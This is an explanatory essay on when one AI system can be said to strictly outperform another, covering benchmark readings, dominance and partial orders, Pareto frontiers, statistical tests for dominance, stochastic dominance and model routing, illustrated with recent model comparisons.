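# When one AI system can be said to strictly outperform another

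## What a claim that one AI system beats another leaves open

Nearly every new AI model is released with a claim that it is better than an older model or a competitor's. But a model can improve at one kind of work, such as writing software, while staying the same or getting worse at another, such as reading charts. A claim that one model is "better", "stronger" or "more capable" than another therefore leaves open which comparison is meant. Claims that one model is safer than another are unclear in the same way, and they have other problems too.

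Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and votes. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, often as the percentage a model gets right. In a pairwise vote, a person sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores or such votes.

### Three readings of one announcement

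On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Claude Fable 5.1, together with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two show "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". Most people would shorten this to "Fable 5.2 is better than Fable 5.1", which can be read in at least three ways.

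The claim could mean that Fable 5.2 is better on every task. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table with 15 lines of results, and the new generation is ahead of the old one on all 15. (Three of the lines, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, compare the Mythos versions.) The size of the gap doesn't matter for this reading, though it varies a lot. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, while on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it rose from 61.5% to 66.1%. A lower score on even one line would make the claim false, and the new models do trail on some lines when other models are included. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 13 lines on which one of the two new models leads the whole field. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's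 own cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, leads on one of the two AA-Briefcase lines.

The sentence could also mean that Fable 5.2 is better on average. Eleven lines of Anthropic's table give percentages for both Fable models, and the plain average of those lines rises from 49.3 to 66.9. A model can have the highest average without leading on every test, because a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines nine evaluations into a single Intelligence Index. According to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon had the top score in four of the nine when it took first place in October. By mid-November Fable 5.2 was first. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own composite, made by fitting a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks.

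An average can rise while a particular skill gets worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "better results on demanding tasks" from both new models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the smaller one, GPT-6.2 Sol, gained two points on the Intelligence Index. It scored three points lower than its predecessor on a separate coding index, mostly because of a 14-point drop on one test, where it more often left key facts out of its answers.

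On the third reading, the claim means that people prefer Fable 5.2 when they see the two models side by side. Arena is a website where visitors chat with models, compare the answers and vote. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, where a higher number goes with more wins. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the rankings every week. Its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) placed Fable 5.1 among the top eight in the week to 15 November, within six points of Opus 5.5, which had 1507. A week later IT之家 reported that Fable 5.2 had entered the table in seventh place with 1503 points, level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Gaps inside the margin of error count as ties, so these voters barely separated Fable 5.2 from its predecessor. Those votes were on general chat, but Arena also keeps a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out jobs of many steps using tools. Fable 5.2 stood first there,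 as 杨 reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026).

Within one month, Fable 5.2 was ahead of Fable 5.1 on every line of a table, well ahead on the average of those lines, and about level with it in the votes on chat. These findings are compatible. Someone who wants a model to run a laboratory's data analysis and someone who wants pleasant conversation could reasonably use them to make opposite decisions about whether to upgrade.

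### Systems, tasks and score profiles

A model's name does not fully identify the system that was tested, because most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on a problem before it answers. FrontierCode 2.0 is a benchmark that tests whether a model's change to a real open-source program is good enough to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on this benchmark at High effort. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per unit of text, but at Max effort it cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score. Fable at Max effort cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below Max.

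For this reason, comparisons should be between systems, where a system is a model together with its settings, its tools and its budget of computation, time or money. Fable 5.2 at High effort and Fable 5.2 at Max effort are two systems, and either could outperform the other. Settings include safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to older and less capable Claude models. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos scores 75.3%. Tools matter most for coding, where the model works inside a program that lets it edit files and run commands. When Artificial Analysis compared Carbon with Opus 5.5 on coding, each ran inside its own company's program, so the result applies to each model combined with that program.

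A task is a piece of work together with the rule for scoring it, and it can be as small as one question or as large as a whole benchmark. The definition has to include the scoring rule because changing the rule can change which system wins. For example, Anthropic lists two results for AA-Briefcase. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on the share of written requirements that a system's work meets, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons of the finished work. The assignments are the same but the winner differs, so it is cleaner to count two tasks, or two criteria. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, each laboratory's scores come from different problems, so scores from different laboratories are not scores on the same task, even though they share the benchmark's name.

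A score is the number a system gets on a task. By convention a higher score is better, so any measure on which lower is better, such as price, has to be reversed first. Another such measure is the rate at which a system guesses when it does not know a fact. Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which becomes a score of 41 for not guessing.

A system's score profile is the list of its scores, one for each task or criterion, in a fixed order. On the first three lines of Anthropic's table (two coding benchmarks and the test of business workflows), Fable 5.2 has the profile (49.1, 69.9, 51.4) and Carbon has (41.1, 61.2, 53.9). Two profiles can be compared only where both have a score. Carbon has no score on seven of the table's 15 lines, so "better on every task" could at most mean better on the other eight. More generally, "every task" means every task on a list that somebody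 chose.

### What kind of ranking each reading gives

Each of the three readings ranks systems, but the rankings have different properties. Mathematicians have a few terms for these properties, and everyday relations are enough to explain them.

"Taller than" is transitive, which means that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Ann is taller than Carla. "Beats" in rock, paper, scissors is not transitive, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

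A relation is complete if it can compare every pair, with ties allowed. Comparison by height is complete, but "is an ancestor of" is not, because neither of two sisters is an ancestor of the other. The ancestor relation is still transitive, because an ancestor of my ancestor is also my ancestor. Rock, paper, scissors is complete but not transitive, so a relation can have either property without the other.

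A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. "Consistent" means that the relation is transitive and never puts anything above itself. Together these conditions rule out loops. If X ranked above Y and Y above X, transitivity would put X above X, which the second condition forbids. For example, suppose one flat ranks above another if it costs no more and is no smaller, and is either cheaper or larger. A flat of 60 square metres at €900 a month then ranks above one of 50 square metres at €1,000. A flat of 40 square metres at €700 is cheaper and smaller than both, so it ranks neither above nor below either of them. To rank it against them, the tenant would have to decide how much a square metre is worth.

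A total order places every pair. Words in a dictionary form one, and so do runners by finishing time, if runners with equal times share a place. (Mathematicians usually keep the term for rankings without ties and call a ranking with ties a weak order.)

"Better on every task" gives only a partial order, which can leave some pairs of systems unranked because each is better on a different task. "Better on average" gives each system one number, so any two systems can be compared. Votes between two systems rank only that pair. Enough votes on every pair give a complete relation, but it need not be transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. An Elo rating puts all the systems in one ranking by replacing the separate results with a single number for each system.

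### A worked example with three systems

The numbers in this example are invented. Systems A, B and C attempt the same three tasks, and each task has a score from 0 to 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 70 | 76.7 |
| C | 95 | 60 | 65 | 73.3 |

Score profiles contain no votes, so for the third reading we instead count each task as one contest, which the system with the higher score wins.

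A leads B by five points on tasks 1 and 2 and ties with it on task 3. A therefore dominates B, which requires only that A be at least as good on every task and better on at least one. "Strictly outperforms" will mean this kind of dominance. A does not uniformly dominate B, because that would require it to be better on every task. A also has the higher average, 80 against 76.7, and it wins two of the task comparisons and draws the third. This pair satisfies all three readings, provided that the first allows ties.

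C beats A on task 1, 95 to 90, and A beats C on the other two tasks. Neither dominates the other, which makes them incomparable. A still has the higher average, 80 against 73.3, and wins two of the three tasks, so A is better than C on the second and third readings but not on the first. The same is true of B and C. C wins task 1 by ten points, B wins task 2 by 15 and task 3 by five, and B has the higher average, 76.7 against 73.3.

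The averages and the contests therefore both give the order A, B, C. The first reading ranks A above B but does not rank C against either.

C's last place depends on weighting the three tasks equally. Suppose a buyer mostly needs task 1 and gives it 80% of the weight, with 10% for each of the others. C's weighted average is then 88.5, compared with 87 for A and 82.5 for B. C could also come first in real votes. If three in four voters bring requests like task 1, and each voter prefers the system that scores higher on their kind of request, C gets 75% of the votes in its matchups with A and B. A stays ahead of B in both cases.

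## Being better on every task

"Better on every task" has three versions, which differ in how they treat ties. Suppose systems A and B have attempted the same d tasks, with scores aᵢ and bᵢ on task i.

- A *weakly dominates* B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every task.
- A *dominates* B if it weakly dominates B and aᵢ > bᵢ on at least one task.
- A *uniformly dominates* B if aᵢ > bᵢ on every task.

Two systems with identical profiles weakly dominate each other, and neither dominates the other.

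Dominance is transitive. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then aᵢ ≥ bᵢ ≥ cᵢ on every task, and aᵢ > bᵢ on at least one. On that task aᵢ > cᵢ, so A dominates C. No system is better than itself on any task, so no system dominates itself, and dominance is therefore a strict partial order.

Philosophers discuss the same conditions as principles about value. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better than another overall if it is at least as good on every dimension of value and better on at least one. (Weak Pareto applies only when it is better on every dimension.) One objection is that there can be too much of a good thing, as when more milk improves a latte up to a point and then spoils it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that the right dimension is closeness to the ideal ratio, not the amount of milk. Similarly, refusing more requests makes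 an AI assistant safer up to a point and useless beyond it, so a suitable score is the share of requests it handles correctly, rather than its refusal rate.

### Incomparable systems are not equal

In the worked example with three systems, A had the profile (90, 80, 70) and C had (95, 60, 65). Neither dominates the other, but they are not equal. If they were, any system that dominates A would also dominate C. Raising A's score by one point on each task gives (91, 81, 71), which dominates A but not C, because C still scores higher on task 1, 95 to 91.

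The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they aren't equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

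With careers, each step is a judgement that someone could reject. One career may really be better without anyone knowing enough to tell, or "better" may be too vague to settle the case. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". The steps are arithmetic for score profiles, so the test proves that A and C are incomparable under dominance. It doesn't settle whether one of them is more capable overall. A buyer who knew what a point on each task was worth could rank them, but dominance doesn't use that information.

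In one of her arguments for parity, Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. Whether or not this is true of artists or careers, it is false of dominance. C, with scores of (95, 60, 65), dominates a system with (90, 60, 65), but if that system scored one point higher on task 2, the two would be incomparable.

A missing score is a separate problem. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes incomparability from noncomparability, where the standard of comparison does not apply to the things being compared. A model that accepts only text has no natural score on a test of reading charts, so someone has to decide whether to give it a zero or drop the test.

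### Subjects, questions and chances

Splitting a benchmark into subjects or single questions can remove dominance but cannot create it. If A dominates B question by question, A also dominates B on the subject averages, because averaging preserves the inequalities. The reverse does not hold, since A can have a higher average in a subject and still do worse than B on many of its questions.

A system can have a much higher average score than another and still do worse on quite a few tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming jobs that experienced engineers had written for the test. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5%. Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on 82 jobs, tied on five and scored lower on 13. On a job about cancelling queued work, Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek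 V4.1 Flash, which came sixth of the seven overall, averaged 75.6%.

Updating a model can also raise its average score while making it worse on some questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two versions of the small open model Llama 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. In physics, one of only four subjects tested, its performance declined on more questions than it improved on.

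Cacioli repeated each question because models often answer differently from one run to the next. "A solves everything that B solves" can therefore mean either that, in the recorded runs, A solved every question that B solved, or that A is at least as likely as B to succeed on every question. Suppose A has a 90% chance of solving each question and B has a 50% chance, independently. On a given question, B succeeds and A fails with probability 0.5 × 0.1, which is 5%. Over 100 questions, the chance that this never happens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. So A will almost never solve every question that B solves, even though A has the better chance on each one. Conversely, A can solve every question that B solves in a lucky run, even though B has the better chance on some questions.

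*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) used BERT, an early language model, to test the claim about chances. Two copies of the same model, differing only in the random numbers used in the last stage of training, disagreed on about 8% of questions. The researchers therefore trained 50 copies of each size and scored each question by the share of copies that got it right. The largest size was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, depending on the benchmark, but worse on at least 1 to 4% of questions. Some, but not all, of those questions had doubtful answer keys.

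Repeated runs on current models allow a quicker check. If A's chance of success is at least as high as B's on every task, then in five tries at each, A should solve at least as many tasks at least once, and at least as many all five times. In the test by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Astra earned them in all five runs on 15 tasks, against nine for Opus 5.5. Luck aside, neither can have the higher chance on every task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports a similar but weaker case, with four attempts at each of 69 programming tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%, but Argon solved more tasks at least once (27.5% against 24.6%), though the difference is only two tasks and could easily be chance.

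Some models succeed at nearly everything that lower-scoring models can do. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra proved 281 and missed only one that any other model proved. In the median of the 36 pairs of models, the lower-scoring model proved just two theorems that the higher-scoring one did not. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work, found no such pattern. On 44 tasks, exactly one of the top eight models passed, and each of the eight had at least two such tasks. Only models outside the top eight passed three more tasks, including a hostage negotiation. Chance may explain part of this, but the contrast suggests that how close models come to dominance depends heavily on the kind of work. The models seem to share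 a single order of difficulty for the theorems but not for the office tasks.

### Tools, prompts and budgets

Changing the conditions of a test can reverse which model does better. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query and compared the grades with human ones. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, 35.6%. With a second prompt, which broke the judgement into a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini matched it 45.1% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 39.0%.

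Budget can also change which model leads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long job fills that space, the surrounding program can write a summary so that the model can continue. Arnal and colleagues found that before the first summary, Claude Sonnet 5 had proved 106 theorems and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had proved 79. By the end of the runs, DeepSeek led by 180 to 152.

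Tools mattered even more. On a sample of 72 theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 43 or 44 and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 36 to 38, depending on the run. When the researchers limited the models to reading and editing files, each proved one. The program a model runs in also affects which theorems it proves. Claude Opus 5 proved 218 of the 341 theorems in Anthropic's Claude Code and 211 in the researchers' own program. It proved 20 only in Claude Code and 13 only in the researchers' program, so the two systems are incomparable even though they use the same model.

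One response is to fix the conditions and claim dominance only under them. Another is to treat the same task under different conditions as separate tasks, such as "theorems proved for $5 each" and "theorems proved for $200 each". Cost can also be a task. On the 129 theorems that all nine models proved, DeepSeek typically cost about a fifth as much as the median model. If cost is on the list of tasks, Astra does not dominate DeepSeek, even though Astra proved 101 more theorems.

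The systems that no other system dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. In the worked example, A and C are on the frontier and B is not, because A dominates B. If price became a fourth task and B were the cheapest of the three, B would be on the frontier too. Adding a task never removes a system from the frontier unless it breaks a tie between systems that score the same on every existing task. When price is a task, a system that is cheaper than all the others is on the frontier even if it fails every other task.

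The system with the highest weighted average is also on the frontier, provided that every task has positive weight. A system that dominated it would do at least as well on every task and better on at least one, so its average would be higher. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* applies this argument to an agent that does not know which of many possible environments it is in. If every environment has positive weight, no other agent does at least as well as the one with the highest weighted average reward in every environment and better in at least one. The theorem needs no assumptions about which environments are in the collection, so its conclusion is modest. Hutter calls Pareto optimality necessary but not sufficient for an optimal agent.

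### A system that can call its rival

Dominance seems easy to achieve if A can call B, because A can pass every question to B and return B's answer. By this argument, A can do at least as well as B on every task, and should dominate B as soon as it adds any ability of its own.

The first half is correct if cost is not on the list. A system that forwards every question to B gets B's scores. To do better than B anywhere, it must sometimes keep its own answer. If it does so on even one question where B was more likely to be right, it does worse than B on that question and no longer dominates B. So the argument requires that the router, the part that decides which model answers, never make this mistake.

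Real routers sometimes send a question to the model that answers it worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to protect users from the errors that an update introduces by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one case, on school mathematics, the best warning signal caught 40% of the questions on which the update had introduced errors. But sending questions back also loses some of the new model's correct answers. Of the three cases that Sheng and Lu single out, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small set of programming problems.

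A perfect router would raise scores considerably. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated the gain for 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Most of its authors work at Martian, which builds routers. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, while a router that always picked the model with the best chance of success would average 88.8%. Two models may be enough for most of the benefit. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that choosing perfectly between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 captured the whole possible gain on its set of benchmarks. But these figures assume that the router already knows which model will do well.

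A system can avoid routing by calling every model and keeping the best answer, but this costs more and requires judging the answers. Fowler and colleagues estimate a result of 91.7% at an average of 93 cents a question, instead of 17 cents. With ten attempts per model, the estimate rises to 95.2% at $9.34 a question. Both estimates assume a judge that is free and never wrong. If cost is included as a task, a system that forwards a question to B is strictly worse than B on that question, because it adds its own cost to B's. It can still cost less on average if it answers easy questions itself, but then it depends on the router again.

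The argument establishes something only about A and B combined. Under the definition of a system used here, A with access to B is a different system from A alone, so the success of the combination is not evidence that A alone can do what B does.

### Small losses within a margin

Scores vary from run to run, so a developer might reasonably ignore a loss of a point or two. Suppose a new version counts as "no worse" if it loses at most two points on any task. Five successive versions score 80, 78.5, 77, 75.5 and 74 on some task. Each new version counts as no worse than the one before it, but the fifth is six points below the first. "No worse within a margin" is therefore not transitive, and a long enough series of updates can lower a score by any amount even if every version passes the comparison with its predecessor.

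Requiring a real gain on at least one task does not fix this problem. Suppose a new version counts as an improvement if it gains more than two points on at least one task and loses at most two on any other. The following versions all qualify.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 73 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 67 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Every update gains three points on one task and loses 1.5 on each of the other two. After three improvements in a row, version 4 has the same scores as version 1. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline instead of its predecessor prevents this drift. With version 1 as the baseline, version 3 would fail because its score of 67 on task 3 is three points lower. The choice of baseline matters in practice because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a margin of error in a comparison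 of this kind.

If A's true score on a task is a tenth of a point higher than B's, A seems to be better on that task, if only by a tenth of a point. Some philosophers would require a minimum margin before calling one thing better than another. Hedden and Muñoz discuss the suggestion that two mildly insightful extra lines would not make a novel better, because the change is too small to register. They answer that a tiny improvement is still an improvement. A measured lead of a tenth of a point may not be real, but that is a matter for statistical testing, not for the definition of dominance.

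### "All" and "virtually all"

A single exception disproves a claim about all tasks, so some definitions require slightly less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" makes the claim stronger than uniform dominance in the domains where it applies, and it preserves transitivity. If A leads B by at least 10 points and B leads C by at least 10, A leads C by at least 20. Required leads add up along a chain just as permitted losses do, but the combined lead still meets the requirement.

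If "better" means better on "virtually all" tasks, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Suppose "virtually all" means at least 95%. If A beats B on 95 of 100 tasks and B beats C on 95, the exceptions may fall on different tasks, so A is guaranteed to beat C on only 90. With enough systems, the relation can even form a cycle, in which each system beats the next and the last beats the first. At least one of these comparisons must fail on each task, because scores on a single task cannot form a cycle. Each comparison can fail on at most 5% of tasks, so a cycle needs at least 20 systems. In practice, a threshold this high ranks systems almost as consistently as dominance does, and much more consistently than a bare majority.

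The share of tasks a system wins also depends on how the tasks are counted. If A beats B on nine tasks out of ten, adding 90 reworded copies of those nine raises A's share from 90% to 99%, although neither system has changed. The copies don't affect whether A dominates B, because A still loses the tenth task. A claim about virtually all tasks therefore needs a stated way of counting them, and "domains of interest" does not provide one. Against each of its eight rivals separately, Astra did at least as well on at least 340 of the 341 theorems. If ties count in its favour, that would satisfy almost any reading of "virtually all", at least on that benchmark. Opus 5.5 lost to Fable 5.1 on 13 of 100 jobs, so its lead would not satisfy a strict reading.

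### How quickly dominance becomes rare

Suppose two systems, A and B, are equally likely to win each of d independent tasks, with no ties. Each wins all d tasks with probability (1/2)ᵈ, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ = 2^(1−d).

| Number of tasks (d) | Chance that one system dominates the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
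| 15 | 0.006% |

Twenty such systems form 190 pairs. With ten tasks, the expected number of pairs in which one system dominates the other is 190/512, or about 0.37. More often than not, there would be no such pair, and all 20 systems would be on the Pareto frontier.

Dominance is far more common among real systems than the formula suggests, because a newer model is usually stronger than the one it replaces and scores on different tasks tend to rise and fall together. Fable 5.2 and its companion Mythos 5.2 beat the previous generation on all 15 rows of Anthropic's table. If the rows were independent and neither side had an advantage, one side would win every row in only one comparison out of 16,384.

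## Testing real models for superiority on every task

A benchmark score is an estimate of a system's true score. A system that answers 500 questions would get a slightly different score on another 500, or on a second run of the same ones. Dominance concerns true scores, and some leads may be luck, so a system that leads on every benchmark may still not dominate its rival.

### Proving dominance and refuting it

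To conclude that A is better than B on each of k tasks, a researcher tests every task separately and makes the claim only if every test succeeds. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Suppose the claim is false because A is no better than B on task 7. At the usual 5% level, the test on task 7 has at most a 5% chance of succeeding by mistake, so the chance that all k tests succeed is also at most 5%. The researcher need not correct for the number of tests, because each extra test must also succeed before the claim can be made.

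The drawback is a loss of power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. If A really is better on ten tasks and each test is independent and has 80% power, all ten succeed with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For 15 tasks, the number of lines in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, the probability is 3.5%. For an 80% chance of confirming all ten leads, each test needs 97.8% power, which takes slightly more than twice as many questions. If A's true accuracy is 70%, B's is 67%, and their answers are independent, one benchmark needs about 3,000 questions for 80% power. Ten benchmarks would need about 6,400 questions each. The programming and theorem-proving tests in the previous section had 100 and 341 problems.

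Leading on every line of a table is weaker evidence of dominance than it seems. Anthropic's new models led the old ones on all 15 lines, which is good evidence that they are better at something. But because scores are noisy, a model that was far better on 14 lines and very slightly worse on the last would still lead on all 15 almost half the time.

The intersection-union test establishes uniform dominance. Ordinary dominance also allows ties, and no finite test can show that two scores are exactly equal. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, consider a shortcut they call the one-test. It counts A as better if A is significantly better on at least one criterion and B is not significantly better on any other. A small test often misses a real loss, so A can pass because the evidence is poor. Jansen and colleagues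 warn that the one-test gives false positives more often than its nominal 5%. The stricter rule, that A must be significantly better on every criterion, misses many real cases.

Dominance is much easier to refute than to establish, because one task on which B is reliably better is enough, however many tasks A wins. A researcher who searches many tasks for such a reversal must correct for the search, since ten independent tests at the 5% level on two equally good systems have a 40% chance of producing at least one false reversal. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

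### Stochastic dominance

Often the particular tasks in a benchmark matter less than the kind of task they represent. The tasks are then a sample, and a buyer wants to know whether A tends to score higher than B on a task drawn at random. A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over B if, for every threshold t, A's chance of scoring at least t is at least as high as B's. Equivalently, anyone who prefers higher scores expects at least as much value from A as from B, however much they care about each extra point.

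When both systems have one score on each of the same equally likely tasks, sorting each system's scores is enough to check for stochastic dominance. Suppose A scores 90, 50 and 70 on three tasks and B scores 50, 65 and 85. In descending order, A has 90, 70 and 50, and B has 85, 65 and 50. A's first two scores are higher than B's and the third is equal, so A stochastically dominates B, even though B scores higher on tasks 2 and 3. Task-by-task dominance implies stochastic dominance, but the reverse isn't true, because sorting ignores which task each score came from.

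Jansen and colleagues extend the idea to several criteria at once. They compare classifiers, which are programs that assign items to categories, over a sample of data sets. On each data set a classifier gets a list of scores, for example for accuracy and for how easily a person can interpret its decisions. A value scale then gives every possible list a number from 0 to 1, and it has to meet two conditions:

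- A list that is at least as good on every criterion and better on one gets a higher value.
- Larger improvements count for at least as much as smaller ones, on those criteria where the size of a difference means something. A gain of ten points in accuracy is larger than a gain of five, but nobody can say whether the step from "poor" to "fair" equals the step from "fair" to "good".

A ranks at least as high as B if its average value over the data sets is at least as high as B's on every scale that meets both conditions. The first condition alone gives ordinary stochastic dominance for several criteria. The second excludes some scales, so the method ranks more pairs. It still leaves a pair unranked when A has the higher average on some of the remaining scales and B has the higher average on others.

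If differences between scores are meaningful on every criterion and every combination of scores is possible, the only scales left are weighted sums of the criteria. A then ranks at least as high as B exactly when A's average over the data sets is at least as high as B's on every criterion. With a single criterion, such as accuracy, this just compares averages. The generalised relation is much weaker than dominance on every data set, because A can have the higher average on every criterion and still do worse than B on most of the data sets.

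Because there are infinitely many scales, a computer searches for the one least favourable to A instead of checking each in turn. The unknowns are the values of the score lists that occur in the data, and both conditions become linear inequalities between these values. The search minimises A's average value minus B's. This makes it a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If the minimum is zero or more, A does at least as well as B on every scale; otherwise, the solution is a scale on which B does better.

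For example, among the three invented systems from the first section, A scored 90, 80 and 70 and C scored 95, 60 and 65. If only the order of scores matters, the worst scale for A gives 95 a value of 1 and every other score a value of 0. On that scale C averages 1/3 and A averages 0, so A does not stochastically dominate C. C does not dominate A either, because a scale that gives 1 to every score of 70 or more and 0 to the rest puts A ahead. If differences between scores are also meaningful, the systems can be compared by their average scores, and A leads by 80 to 73.3.

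The data sets are only a sample, so Jansen and colleagues add a permutation test. They pool the results of both classifiers, split them at random into two groups of equal size and solve the linear program again. Ten data sets allow 184,756 such splits, but a random selection is enough. The test succeeds if the minimum from the original data is higher than 95% of the minimums from the random splits. Success is good evidence of a systematic difference in A's favour, but it doesn't strictly prove that A dominates B. Jansen and colleagues would have preferred to test the hypothesis that A does not dominate B, but they found this too hard to analyse.

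A simulation compared the new test with the rule that requires a significant lead on every criterion. It used seven simulated classifiers and two criteria, and in ten of the 21 pairs one classifier truly dominated the other. The number of data sets varied from 7 to 18, and the size of the differences also varied. In all 12 settings, the new test recovered the true relations at least as well as the rule did.

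### Different models solve different questions

If one model had the best chance of success on every question, a router that picked the best model for each question would do no better than that model alone. The gain from perfect routing therefore measures how far the leading model is from dominating the others.

Fowler and colleagues estimated that such a router would raise the average score from 82.4% to 88.8%, as the previous section noted. They found a gain on all 16 benchmarks. The smallest was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the best model already scored 98.8% and perfect routing added 0.7 points. The largest was on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 70.5% to 86.4%. So each benchmark had at least one question that another model was more likely than the leading model to answer correctly.

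Luck can make such a gain appear when none exists. Suppose 21 identical models each have a 50% chance of solving a question, and each tries it ten times. The luckiest model will succeed 7.9 times on average. A researcher who takes the best record at face value would conclude that choosing the right model raises the chance of solving the question from 50% to 79%, even though the choice makes no difference.

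Fowler and colleagues faced this problem because they had only ten runs of each model on each question. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so they fitted a curve to its decline and used the level at which the curve flattens out as their estimate for unlimited runs. The correction lowered the average only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it lowered the figure for the programming test BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%. Extrapolating from ten runs is risky, since their simulations suggested that the error follows a simple formula only from about 50 runs. But the average gain is about ten times the average correction, so the existence of a gain does not depend on the details of the extrapolation.

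The paper reports that perfect routing reduces errors by 54%, but this figure is the average of the percentage reductions on 16 benchmarks, each weighted equally. For example, a rise from 95.1% to 99.3% on an easy programming test counts as an 86% reduction in errors. The average error rate across the benchmarks falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. The models tested are from 2025 and include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gain may not hold for current models.

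### When the ranking depends on the language

Developers add logging statements to a program to record what it is doing, so that someone can later find out why it failed. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, removed such statements from real code in six programming languages and asked seven models to restore them. The overall score depends first on whether the model puts the statement in the right place, and then on what the statement contains.

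Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six languages. Gemini led Claude by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every language, with its smallest leads in C#, Go and JavaScript. Gemini therefore uniformly dominated all six rivals on overall scores by language. The order below the top two varied by language. Kimi K2.5 was third in Java and Go, GLM-5 in C++ and C#, and GPT-5.4 in Python, while Kimi and GPT-5.4 tied for third in JavaScript. The six rankings were still very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.912, where 1 means identical.

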